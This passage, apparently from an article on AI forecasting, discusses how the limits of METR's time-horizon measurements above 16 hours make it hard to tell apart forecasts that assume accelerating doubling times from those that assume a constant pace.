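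The forecasts also depend on horizons that METR can't yet measure well. In May 2026, it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half is about 250 working hours, or four doublings above 16 hours. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the four together take only 14% less time than at a constant pace. An error of that size in the doubling time would hide the difference. Lifland's threshold of ten years is about ten doublings above 16 hours. The two curves would be easy to tell apart by then, but measuring the difference would require tasks that take people years.
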